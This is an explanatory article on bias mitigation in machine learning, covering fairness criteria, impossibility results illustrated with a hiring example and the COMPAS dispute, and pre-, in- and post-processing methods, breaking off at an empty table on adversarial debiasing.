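# Substantive, procedural and organisational approaches to bias mitigation in machine learning

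## The three kinds of measure and the terms they use

Bias mitigation in machine learning means preventing or reducing unfair results from computer models that learn patterns from past data and then score, sort or rank people. Employers use such models to choose applicants, lenders to set credit terms and hospitals to assign care. The measures are of three kinds. Substantive measures set requirements for the results, for instance that a model make errors equally often for men and women. Procedural safeguards set requirements for how a decision is made, including what information goes into it and whether the person affected can challenge it. Organisational governance covers the roles, duties, records, reviews and incentives by which a company or public body manages bias in the systems it builds or uses.

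### A hiring model

Suppose an employer receives 100 applications from group A, 50 of them from people qualified for the job, and 100 from group B, 20 of them from qualified people. A and B are protected groups, which means that the members of each share a characteristic, such as sex or race, and discrimination law forbids treating people unequally because of it. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have a given property, so the base rate of being qualified is 50% in A and 20% in B. The example takes these figures as given, but in real life a gap like this has causes, such as schooling, earlier jobs and who heard about the vacancy. People in the field disagree about whether an employer should treat the gap as a fact to predict or a wrong to correct.

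The employer trains a model on records of past applicants. Each record holds features, such as degree, years of experience and postcode, and a label, which is the recorded answer the model learns to predict, such as "good hire" or "not a good hire". For each new applicant, the model produces a score between 0 and 1. The employer sets a threshold, perhaps 0.6, and interviews everyone who scores above it. Even if the employer deletes race from the records, the scores may still depend on race, because some of the remaining features may be proxies, which carry information about a protected characteristic. Postcode is the usual example.

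Now let the model select 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, selected (true positives, TP) | 40 | 16 |
| Qualified, rejected (false negatives, FN) | 10 | 4 |
| Unqualified, selected (false positives, FP) | 5 | 8 |
| Unqualified, rejected (true negatives, TN) | 45 | 72 |
| All selected | 45 | 24 |

Three rates summarise these counts. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, define them as follows:

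- True positive rate (TPR) = TP / (TP + FN), the share of qualified people whom the model identifies as qualified. It is 40/50 in A and 16/20 in B, so 80% in both.
- False positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN), the share of unqualified people whom the model wrongly identifies as qualified. It is 5/50 and 8/80, so 10% in both.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) = TP / (TP + FP), the share of selected people who really are qualified. It is 40/45, or 89%, in A and 16/24, or 67%, in B.

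The last figure differs between the groups even though the model's error rates are the same in both. Group B has more unqualified applicants, so the same 10% rate produces more mistakes. Whether that counts as unfair depends on the fairness criterion.

Carey and Wu point out that all such figures protect only the "average" member of a group and guarantee nothing to any single applicant. A real employer also could not fill in the whole table, because it learns how the people it hired performed but never how the people it rejected would have performed.

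### Where bias gets in

*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US standards agency NIST, sorts the sources of bias into three categories. Systemic bias comes from institutional rules and practices that favour some social groups over others. It can occur even if nobody involved is prejudiced, as long as most people follow the existing norms. Statistical bias is systematic error in data or computation, typically because a sample does not represent the population. Human bias is systematic error in people's thinking, most of which they do not notice.

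All of these can affect the hiring model. If the firm's recruiters have visited the same few universities for years, and most students from group B went elsewhere, the data contain few past hires from B. This gap has a systemic origin, but it also creates a statistical problem, because the model has few examples of good applicants from B to learn from.

Bias can also enter through the choice of what to predict. The employer cares about future performance but may have only managers' ratings, so the ratings become the label, along with any prejudice in them. Carey and Wu describe a well-known case of a badly chosen label, which Obermeyer and colleagues exposed in 2019. A health-risk tool applied to roughly 200 million people a year in the United States used the predicted cost of each patient's care as a measure of how ill the patient was. Black patients face more barriers to care and generally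 spend less on it, so even a perfect prediction of cost would tend to understate how ill they were. Only 17.7% of the patients the tool assigned to extra care were Black, and correcting the bias would have raised the share to 46.5%.

Engineers fitting the model also decide how to treat outliers, fill in missing values and simplify complicated data, and a formula that fits most past records may fit the rest poorly. A recruiter using the resulting score may defer to it without reading the application, or overrule it only for applicants who seem familiar. Schwartz and colleagues list automation complacency and confirmation bias among the human biases, and warn that making people aware of a bias does not give them control over it.

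According to Schwartz and colleagues, most remedies address the computational part of the problem, with more representative datasets and fairer algorithms. They consider this work vital but think organisations turn to technical fixes too readily, and they do not expect any combination of practices to remove bias altogether.

### Telling the families apart

One way to classify a measure is by what an inspector would need to see to check that the employer had complied.

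Results alone show whether a substantive measure has been met. If a rule requires the hiring model to have the same true positive rate in both groups, the inspector needs only the counts in the table. It doesn't matter whether the employer achieved them by careful design or by luck.

To check a procedural safeguard, the inspector needs to see how individual decisions were made. The employer might have to tell each rejected applicant the main reasons and, on request, have the application reviewed by someone with the authority to change the decision. An employer can meet that requirement even if every review ends in a second rejection. Other procedural safeguards apply to the model itself, such as a ban on using postcode as an input.

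Organisational governance concerns the body responsible for the model. The employer might have to appoint a manager who answers for the hiring model, reviews its figures every quarter and has the power to withdraw it. The inspector would ask for a record of the appointment, the minutes of the reviews and evidence that someone acted on the findings.

US discrimination law makes a distinction that roughly matches the one between results and process. Disparate treatment, as Schwartz and colleagues describe it, means treating someone less favourably than similarly situated people because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact arises when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, and the evidence for it usually starts with statistics on outcomes. In disability cases, such statistics may not be enough. An applicant who does badly on a timed test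 because of a disability can lose a job they could have done well. Equal results for disabled and non-disabled applicants as groups would not reveal this problem or fix it, because the remedy is an accommodation, a change in the process for that person.

Some measures are hard to classify. A law might require every employer that uses a hiring model to commission a yearly bias audit and publish each group's selection rate. The auditor measures results, 45% against 24% in the example, but the employer complies whatever the rates are, so the law does not constrain outputs. It imposes a duty on the organisation, and it may also give applicants information they could use to contest a decision. If lawmakers added a minimum ratio between the two rates, the same audit would enforce a substantive measure.

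In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) faced this difficulty with disclosure rules in general and classified them by purpose. When disclosure is meant to inform the public, they treat it as a goal in itself, which a regulator can pursue by various means. When it is meant to make managers more aware of their firm's effects on society, they treat it as a basic form of regulating management. By that reasoning, a rule that requires only an audit belongs with organisational governance, but only marginally, because it doesn't require anyone to act on the findings.

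### Where the distinctions come from

The contrast between judging results and judging procedures owes much to John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1999) separated three cases. In perfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard for the right outcome and a procedure that is sure to produce it. For example, if several people should share a cake equally, the person who cuts it will cut equal slices if they must take the last piece. In imperfect procedural justice, the standard exists but no procedure always meets it. A criminal trial should convict the guilty and nobody else, but a court that follows every rule will sometimes reach the wrong verdict. In pure procedural justice, there is no independent standard, and the outcome is fair because a fair procedure produced it. If people freely enter a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, any resulting distribution of money is fair.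 The bets must actually have taken place, since a distribution is not fair merely because fair bets could have produced it.

*Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, classes both of Rawls's examples, dividing a cake and a criminal trial, as "impure" cases, in which the procedure is just because its outcomes are just. In the pure case, the outcome is just because the procedure is.

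Hiring looks most like the trial. If being qualified is a fact about applicants that the employer is trying to discover, then the 14 qualified people whom the model rejects and the 13 unqualified people whom it selects are errors, like wrongful verdicts. But if 24 equally qualified applicants remain for 10 posts, no choice among them is the correct one, and drawing lots would be fair in the pure sense. Judging the model by its error rates therefore depends on trusting the employer's notion of "qualified". If that notion partly reflects the employer's own habits, the error rates are a less reliable measure and there is more reason to care about the procedure.

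Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society. He held that pure procedural justice is possible only when those institutions are just, a condition that a single employer can hardly meet. If unequal schooling shaped the pool of applicants, even a flawless selection process does not make the outcome just.

Psychologists studied procedure by asking what people perceive as fair. *Procedural Justice* (Bobocel and Gosse, 2015) traces this work to the early 1970s, when the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began running simulated legal disputes. Thibaut and Walker distinguished process control, the opportunity to present evidence, from outcome control, power over the verdict. Disputants preferred procedures that gave them process control, and thought them fairer, even when a third party alone decided the verdict. Later researchers repeatedly replicated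 this finding, including when people disliked the outcome.

The psychologist Gerald Leventhal, who studied how people allocate resources, proposed in 1980 six rules by which they might judge a procedure. Carried over to hiring, they come out roughly like this:

- Consistency: the employer treats all applicants alike, this year and next.
- Bias suppression: nobody decides out of self-interest or fixed preconceptions.
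- Accuracy: decisions rest on as much good information as possible.
- Correctability: there is a way to reverse a mistaken rejection.
- Representativeness: the process reflects the concerns of every group it affects.
- Ethicality: the methods fit applicants' moral values, which might rule out covert searches of their private lives.

The list was largely speculation when Leventhal published it, as Bobocel and Gosse note, but later studies supported it. Greenberg asked managers in 1986 what had made their own performance evaluations fair or unfair, and they mentioned consistent standards and the ability to appeal.

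The founders took different views of how procedure relates to outcome. Thibaut and Walker held that the fairness of a procedure is objectively independent of the fairness of its outcome, since a court can convict a guilty person by a flawed procedure. Leventhal argued that people's perception of a fair outcome depends on their perception of the procedure. The two claims are compatible, because the first is about facts and the second is about perceptions. Together they point to a slight problem for bias mitigation, since an employer that gives rejected applicants a hearing may leave them more satisfied without changing who gets the job.

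A separate literature, on regulation, examines the organisation behind the decision. Coglianese and Lazer observe that a regulator can intervene at a firm's planning, acting or output stage. Performance-based rules specify outputs, much as substantive measures do. Technology-based rules prescribe equipment or steps, much like procedural safeguards. Management-based regulation requires a firm to write its own plan for reaching a public goal, but leaves most of the plan's content to the firm. This closely resembles organisational measures, but the match is incomplete because Coglianese and Lazer classify rules that governments impose, while a company can also adopt fairness governance voluntarily.

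Their example from food safety is a set of rules that the US Department of Agriculture issued in 1996. Meat and poultry processors must identify the hazards at each stage of production, find the points where they can control them and set a limit for each point. They must then monitor those points, correct any breach and keep records. The department does not approve the plan in advance, but its inspectors may read the plan and the records and take their own samples.

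Coglianese and Lazer expect this approach to work well when firms differ greatly and regulators find outputs hard to monitor. Both conditions plausibly hold for hiring models, since even employers cannot observe the full table of errors. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) extend the argument to AI in general, for which they consider fixed regulatory barriers unrealistic. The weakness is that a firm can write an excellent plan and still run a biased model. Coglianese and Lazer also concede that it is often unclear what good management is.

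### Other names for the same things

Substantive measures target fairness in results, which many writers on machine learning call "distributive" or "outcome" fairness. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use those terms in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* and observe that most existing metrics and mitigation methods address this kind of fairness and neglect "procedural" or "process" fairness. Their notion of procedural fairness is narrower than the procedural family described above. It covers whether a model applies the same decision logic across individuals or groups, but not notice, appeal or human review.

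"Substantive" has a second meaning. Ben Green uses "substantive algorithmic fairness" for an approach that attends to social hierarchy. Requiring equal true positive rates is a substantive measure in the first sense because it constrains outputs, but it may leave the hierarchy between A and B unchanged, in which case it would not be substantive in Green's sense.

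## Fairness criteria for a model's outputs

Most substantive measures can be stated as a formula that a model's results must satisfy. For the hiring model, G is an applicant's group, D = 1 if the model selects the applicant, Y = 1 if the applicant is qualified, and S is the score. P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) is then the probability that the model selects a qualified member of group A.

### What each criterion demands

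Demographic parity requires the same selection rate in each group:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

The criterion rests on the moral claim that groups should share jobs or loans in proportion to the number who apply, regardless of their recorded qualifications. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) considers it well suited to employment and admissions, but hard to motivate when a court predicts crime. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026) illustrates it with the same base rates as the hiring example and a tool that recommends 30 people from each group. B has only 20 qualified applicants, so at least 10 of the 30 recommended from B must be unqualified, while at least 20 qualified people in A miss out.

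Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raise two objections to demographic parity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. First, an employer could choose carefully in group A and carelessly in group B and still comply, as long as the percentages matched. This can happen without ill will if the training data contain few people from B. Second, demographic parity rules out a perfect model, which would select 50 people from A and 20 from B. Someone who thinks the gap between 50 and 20 is itself an injustice will not find the second objection very persuasive. A weaker version, conditional statistical parity, requires equal rates only among people who share some legitimate attribute, such as a professional licence. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) lists it among the standard criteria.

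Hardt and colleagues proposed two alternatives. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Equalised odds adds the same condition for unqualified applicants (Y = 0), so the false positive rates must match too. The moral claim is that people who are alike in the respect that matters should have the same chance, whatever their group. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, call this a principle of horizontal equity. Hardt and colleagues add an argument about incentives. If a model identifies qualified applicants less reliably in B, the employer must either accept worse results in A or collect better information about B, so the employer, rather than B's applicants, bears the burden of poor prediction.

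Predictive parity requires equal positive predictive values:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

Penn and Patty (2026) write in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* that a positive decision should carry the same information regardless of who receives it. If it does not, a manager who knows this has a reason to trust the selected candidates from one group less, including those who are fully qualified.

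Calibration extends this idea from decisions to scores. For every score s:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B)

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, use a stricter form of calibration, in which the proportion of applicants with score s who are qualified must equal s in each group. For example, 70% of the applicants who score 0.7 must be qualified in each group. They argue that without calibration, a decision-maker has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently according to their group.

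A calibrated score can still violate predictive parity. Suppose the employer selects everyone above 0.6, and the only scores above that line are 0.7 and 0.9. In group A, 30 people score 0.9 and 10 score 0.7, so 34 of the 40 selected are qualified, or 85%. In group B, 10 people have each score, so 16 of the 20 selected are qualified, or 80%. Each score means the same in both groups, but a larger share of those selected in A score 0.9.

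Many writers regard calibration as the strongest candidate for a real requirement of fairness, because error rates also depend on how risk is spread within a group. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) disputes the usual argument for calibration, that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for members of different groups. The argument faces the reference class problem, a long-standing problem in probability. Every applicant belongs to many groups at once, so a score of 0.7 may be accurate for women as a whole but wrong for women over 50.

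Individual fairness does not compare groups at all. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, require that similar people receive similar treatment. Let d(i, j) measure, from 0 to 1, how much applicants i and j differ with respect to the job, and let M(i) stand for the probabilities the model assigns to i's possible outcomes. Then, for every pair of applicants:

distance(M(i), M(j)) ≤ d(i, j)

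For a yes-or-no decision, the distance between two applicants' outcomes can be the difference between their chances of selection. This difference cannot exceed the distance between the applicants themselves, so if they differ by 0.1 and one has a 70% chance, the other must have between 60% and 80%. A fixed threshold breaks this rule because two nearly identical applicants can fall on opposite sides of it, so the model has to use some randomness.

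Carey and Wu link individual fairness to Aristotle's idea of justice as consistency. They also note its weak point: someone has to define similarity. Dwork and colleagues want the similarity measure to be public and open to revision, and expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to supply it.

What individual fairness requires depends on the choice of d. If all qualified applicants count as identical under d, and so do all unqualified ones, individual fairness implies equalised odds, because everyone within each group must have the same chance of selection. A regulator could instead adjust d for unequal schooling, much as some college admissions offices add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students. Individual fairness would then push the model towards demographic parity.

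### The conflict in the hiring example

The hiring model meets some of these criteria and fails others.

| Criterion | Figure compared | Group A | Group B | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rate | 45% | 24% | No |
| Equal opportunity | TPR | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| Equalised odds | TPR and FPR | 80% and 10% | 80% and 10% | Yes |
| Predictive parity | PPV | 89% | 67% | No |

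Bias audits often report the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Here, the ratio is 24/45, or 0.53.

Suppose the employer wants to keep equalised odds and raise B's positive predictive value to A's 89%. If it still selects 8 unqualified people from B, it would need to select 64 qualified ones, but B has only 20. It could instead keep the 16 qualified people it already selects from B and cut the unqualified ones from 8 to 2. B's positive predictive value would then be 16/18, or 89%. But its false positive rate would be 2/80, or 2.5%, against 10% in A, so equalised odds would no longer hold.

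Chouldechova derived an identity that explains why repairs like this fail. Take a group of n people with base rate p. The model selects TPR × p × n qualified people and FPR × (1 − p) × n unqualified ones. By the definition of positive predictive value, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified people among the selected for each qualified one. Therefore:

FPR × (1 − p) × n = TPR × p × n × (1 − PPV)/PPV

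Dividing both sides by (1 − p) × n gives the identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

In group A, p/(1 − p) is 0.5/0.5 = 1 and (1 − PPV)/PPV is 5/40 = 0.125, so the false positive rate is 1 × 0.125 × 0.8 = 10%. In group B, the first two factors are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and 8/16 = 0.5, so the false positive rate is also 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 10%.

If both groups had the same positive predictive value and the same true positive rate, only p/(1 − p) would differ on the right-hand side. It is four times as large in A as in B, so the false positive rate would also have to be four times as large in A. When base rates are unequal, all three measures can be equal across the groups only if the false positive rate is zero in both or the model selects no qualified people.

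An imperfect model could satisfy both equalised odds and predictive parity by selecting only applicants who are clearly qualified. Suppose it selected 40 qualified people from group A, 16 from group B and nobody else. Of the 60 people it rejected from A, 10 would be qualified (17%), compared with 4 of the 84 from B (5%), so a rejection would be weaker evidence that someone from A was unqualified. Sufficiency, which is stricter than predictive parity, also requires these shares to match, so the model would fail it.

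Demographic parity also conflicts with equalised odds when base rates differ. If two groups have the same error rates, the gap between their selection rates is (TPR − FPR) times the gap between their base rates. In the example, this is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, the difference between selection rates of 45% and 24%. The gap disappears only if TPR equals FPR, in which case the model is as likely to select an unqualified person as a qualified one.

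### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for scores. They considered strict calibration within each group and two balance conditions, which require the average score of qualified people to be the same in both groups, and likewise for unqualified people. A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

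The hiring example shows why. Let q be the average score of qualified applicants and u the average score of unqualified ones, and suppose each average is the same in both groups. If the scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of qualified people in each group. In A this gives 50q + 50u = 50, or q + u = 1. In B it gives 20q + 80u = 20, or q + 4u = 1. Both equations hold only if u = 0 and q = 1, so every qualified applicant must score 1 and everyone else 0. With equal base rates the two equations would be identical, and even a useless score that gave everyone the base rate would satisfy them.

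Kleinberg and colleagues note that this argument applies equally to human decision-makers. The problem is also older than machine learning. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) points out that researchers studying educational and employment tests showed in the 1960s and 1970s that several definitions of fairness could not all hold at once.

Matsui Smola and Smola also prove that no finite checklist of criteria can certify fairness. If the two groups' data differ in any way, a model that meets every criterion on the list still violates some other one, even when base rates are equal. That other criterion is a mathematical function that detects a difference between the groups, and it need not measure anything people care about.

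### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became public in 2016 through COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 and matched them with later criminal records. It treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. In this setting a false positive harms the person, who appears dangerous but is not arrested again. These figures come from the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*:

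| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised COMPAS's false positive rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to receive a higher-risk score. The vendor, Northpointe, rejected the charge of racial bias, and its reply, equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, argued that the tool met predictive parity, meaning that a higher-risk score was about equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova's analysis of the data found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated and met predictive parity at the relevant cut-offs, but had unequal error rates.

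Both sets of figures satisfy the identity. For Black defendants, 1.06 × 0.588 × 0.720 gives 45%, and for white defendants, 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 gives 23%. ProPublica and Northpointe were describing the same table but disagreed about which rows mattered. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica quoted the view that a score might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and still biased from the defendant's.

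Unequal base rates explain only part of the gap in false positive rates. If white defendants had had the same positive predictive value and true positive rate as Black defendants, their false positive rate would have been 27%, compared with the actual rates of 23% for white defendants and 45% for Black defendants. Unequal base rates made some imbalance unavoidable under predictive parity, but its size also depended on the score and the cut-off.

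Chouldechova calculated how such an imbalance could affect sentences. Under a simple policy that gives high-risk defendants a longer sentence, the average difference in sentence between two groups is the extra time multiplied by the difference in their chances of being rated high-risk. With ProPublica's rates and a hypothetical extra 10 months, among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants would serve about two months more on average than white defendants.

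*ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) identifies a processing error in ProPublica's data that raised the two-year reoffending rate for all defendants from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error changes the predictive values but has little effect on the error rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands. The data also record arrests rather than crimes, which is a larger source of uncertainty. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, all the figures in the table are distorted.

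### Approximate fairness

The impossibility theorems concern exact equality, which few employers or regulators would insist on. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed the groups' false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive values each to differ by up to five percentage points. They searched a grid of possible values and found many combinations within these limits when base rates differed by less than 20 points.

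A good enough model can still pass in the hiring example, where the base rates are 30 points apart. Suppose it selects 40 qualified and 3 unqualified people from A, and 16 qualified and 2 unqualified people from B. The true positive rate is 80% in both groups, the false positive rates are 6% and 2.5%, and the positive predictive values are 93% and 89%. This requires a more accurate model than the original, which selected 13 unqualified people in total rather than 5.

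A much worse model can also pass if it selects very few people, because a tolerance in percentage points is easy to meet when all the rates are small. Suppose a model selects 5 qualified and 2 unqualified people from A, and 2 qualified and 1 unqualified from B. The true positive rate is 10% in both groups, the false positive rates are 4% and 1.25%, and the positive predictive values are 71% and 67%. Every gap is under five percentage points, but an unqualified applicant from A is still more than three times as likely to be selected as one from B.

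Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets for acceptable selections, and in many cases found them for any number of people selected. In diabetes records where the base rates of women and men differed by 45 percentage points, a fair selection existed only if it covered 5% to 10% of patients. For a Ukrainian school examination, no selection of any size was fair, although the base rates were only 4% for girls and 11% for boys. The identity makes this less surprising, because it depends on the ratio of the two groups' odds, p/(1 − p), which is large here even though the gap in percentage points is small. Because the search used the true outcomes to pick people, it proves that fair selections exist, but not that a model could find them from the features of new applicants.

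These results are compatible with the approximate version of the theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues, under which a case must come closer to equal base rates or perfect prediction as the permitted gaps shrink towards zero. A permitted gap of five points leaves room for many ordinary cases. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that adjusts a model's outputs to come as close as possible to demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity together. The paper reports small violations of these criteria with little loss of performance.

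Elzayn and Goldin calculated how much unfairness remains to be distributed. For a score that is correct on average across the whole population, a weighted sum of the calibration gaps and the balance gaps equals what they call the total unfairness budget:

budget = mean squared error × (A's share of the qualified − A's share of the unqualified)

The version for yes-or-no models treats each decision as a score. In the hiring example, 56 of the 69 selected people are qualified, so selection counts as a score of 0.81, and rejection counts as 0.11. Group A supplies 71% of the qualified applicants and 38% of the unqualified ones. Multiplying this gap of 0.33 by the mean squared error of 0.115 gives a budget of 0.038. Equalised odds holds, so differences in error rates use none of it. The selected people account for 0.017, because their positive predictive value is 89% in group A and 67% in group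 B. The rejected people account for the other 0.021, because 18% of those from A are qualified, compared with 5% of those from B.

Making a model more accurate shrinks its unfairness budget, the sum of its gaps on the different fairness criteria. A change that leaves accuracy the same can only move unfairness from one criterion to another. In tests on the COMPAS data, Elzayn and Goldin found that methods that reduced one kind of gap tended to increase another, and to increase the total because they made predictions worse. A small budget does not guarantee that each gap is small, because gaps in opposite directions cancel in the sum.

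### What the theorems leave open

These results do not establish which criterion is right. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend a way of resolving the conflict, and Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. The theorems also do not show that fairness requires every criterion in the conflict. Someone who thinks that only calibration matters, or that only equalised odds does, faces no dilemma.

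The choice of fairness metric depends partly on how a prediction is used. When a high-risk score leads to a harsher sentence, false positives cause the harm. Chouldechova notes that some risk scores instead direct people to support, in which case false negatives harm those who miss out on it. Napolitano reports that a draft European standard on AI bias, prEN 18283, acknowledges that developers cannot optimise all the metrics at once. The draft would require developers to choose and justify a metric for each risk, and to set their tolerances before testing.

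The theorems also take base rates as given. Penn and Patty drop that assumption and let people respond to how an institution will classify them. In their model, the institution first equalises error rates between groups, then changes the rewards or penalties attached to its decisions until both groups behave alike. Base rates are then equal, so equalised odds and predictive parity can hold together. But the same decision may carry different consequences for different groups. An employer might have to offer recruits from B higher pay to get more people from B to train for the job, which raises a new question of equal treatment.

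Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, attributes the impasse to analysing one decision procedure in isolation. A wider analysis of the hiring example would cover why only 20 of B's applicants are qualified when 50 of A's are, and whether the employer could train promising applicants instead of rejecting them.

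## Methods that make a model meet a criterion

An engineer can enforce a chosen fairness criterion by changing the data before training, the training itself, or the decisions based on the trained model's scores. Researchers call these pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing. They differ in how much of the system the employer must control and in whether it must know each new applicant's group.

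### Before training: reweighing

Suppose the hiring model's training records have the same make-up as the present pool, with 50% of the records from group A and 20% of those from group B labelled "qualified". A model trained on them will learn to use membership of A, or any proxy for it, as evidence that an applicant is qualified. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) found that deleting group membership from the records does not always remove the disparity, because proxies remain.

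Their alternative, reweighing, keeps every record and changes how much each one counts. A record from group a with label y gets the weight

w(a, y) = P(a) × P(y) / P(a, y)

Here P(a) is the share of records from group a, P(y) is the share with label y, and P(a, y) is the share with both. The numerator is the share expected to have both if group and label were unrelated. In the example, half of the 200 records come from A and 35% of all records are labelled qualified, so the expected share of records from A labelled qualified is 17.5%. The actual share is 25%, so their weight is 0.175/0.25 = 0.70.

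| | Records | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, qualified | 50 | 17.5% | 25% | 0.70 | 35 |
| A, unqualified | 50 | 32.5% | 25% | 1.30 | 65 |
| B, qualified | 20 | 17.5% | 10% | 1.75 | 35 |
| B, unqualified | 80 | 32.5% | 40% | 0.81 | 65 |

The weighted share of qualified people is now 35% in both groups. During training, a mistake about a qualified person from B counts two and a half times as much as one about a qualified person from A.

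For learning algorithms that cannot use weights, Kamiran and Calders resample the records, duplicating some and dropping others until each of the four categories reaches its weighted size. Their more intrusive method, "massaging", changes labels. The number of labels to change in each group is the gap in base rates times the product of the group sizes, divided by the total number of records, which here is 0.30 × 100 × 100/200 = 15. A preliminary model ranks everyone, and massaging then relabels the 15 highest-ranked unqualified people in B as qualified and the 15 lowest-ranked qualified people in A as unqualified. In their experiments, massaging and a form of resampling that concentrates on borderline cases worked especially well, reducing disparity with little loss of accuracy.

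Reweighing requires knowing the group of each past applicant but not of new ones. It is meant to achieve demographic parity, but it equalises selection rates only in the training data. If qualified people from B have fewer years of experience on average than those from A, a model that rewards experience will still select a smaller share of them.

The method also makes most sense if the gap in the labels is a product of bias. One of Kamiran and Calders's scenarios is an employment bureau whose records systematically favour white men for senior posts. If the gap is real, the weights distort the model's predictions. A model given only an applicant's group would learn to predict a 35% chance of being qualified for everyone, when the correct figures for the two groups are 50% and 20%.

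Reweighing has worked fairly well in a newer setting, training on synthetic data, which consists of artificial records that imitate real ones to protect people's privacy. Generating these records can add new disparities. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) reports that pre-processing corrected the original bias and a substantial part of the added bias. Reweighing reduced accuracy somewhat, but less than the other pre-processing methods tested.

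### During training: reductions

Ordinary training looks for the model with the fewest errors. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, look for the fewest errors among models that violate a fairness criterion by no more than a chosen amount. They treat this as a game between a learner, which picks the model, and a second player, which sets a penalty λ for each fairness constraint. The learner tries to minimise the following sum and the second player tries to maximise it:

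error rate + sum over constraints of λ × (violation − permitted violation)

The game runs in rounds:

1. The penalties start out equal, so those for opposite violations cancel and the learner trains an ordinary model.
2. The second player measures the model's violations and raises the penalties on the constraints it breaks.
3. The learner trains a new model, with the penalties converted into a cost for each possible decision about each record.
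4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until neither player could improve its result by more than a small preset amount.

The final product is a collection of the models from all the rounds. For each applicant, the system picks one of them at random and uses its decision.

The conversion in step 3 makes the method general. Suppose the criterion is demographic parity, an ordinary mistake has a loss of 1, and the penalties currently add 0.1 to the loss for selecting anyone from A and subtract 0.1 from the loss for selecting anyone from B. If an applicant has a probability s of being qualified, rejecting them has an expected loss of s. Selecting them has an expected loss of 1 − s + 0.1 in A and 1 − s − 0.1 in B. Selection therefore has the lower expected loss above s = 0.55 in A and above s = 0.45 in B, compared with 0.5 in both groups without penalties. If the learner has the applicant's group as an input,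 it will end up applying these two thresholds. Otherwise, it will approximate them using features that differ between the groups.

The learner can be almost any standard algorithm. As *BiMi Sheets* (2025) notes, it needs no information about the fairness constraint or anyone's group, because the costs already contain it. The method covers demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds. It cannot handle predictive parity or calibration, which compare people according to the model's own output, so changing the model changes who is compared. An employer that does not want the random draw can instead try a grid of fixed penalties and keep the single model with the best balance, although this becomes impractical with more than a few groups.

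Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on four datasets of 7,918 to 60,420 people, covering income, reoffending, the bar exam and prestigious occupations. It generally performed as well as or better than the other methods. Reweighing gave good accuracy for the disparity it achieved, but that disparity was often still substantial. Post-processing reduced disparity to a level statistically indistinguishable from zero, but sometimes increased errors. Almost all the methods could remove most of the disparity with little effect on accuracy, except on the Dutch census data.

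### During training: adversarial debiasing

A neural network can learn to meet a fairness criterion by competing with a second network. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) trains a predictor to do its task while an adversary learns to predict each person's group from the predictor's output. If the adversary is no more accurate with the output than without it, the output contains no information about the group, which is demographic parity. For equalised odds, the adversary also receives the true label, so the output helps it only if the output contains information about the group that the label does not.

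Each training step adjusts the predictor's weights to reduce prediction errors, leaving out any part of the adjustment that would also reduce the adversary's errors. The step also includes a term that increases the adversary's errors, and the parameter α controls the strength of this term.

Zhang and colleagues used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and aimed for equalised odds between women and men. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%.

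| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
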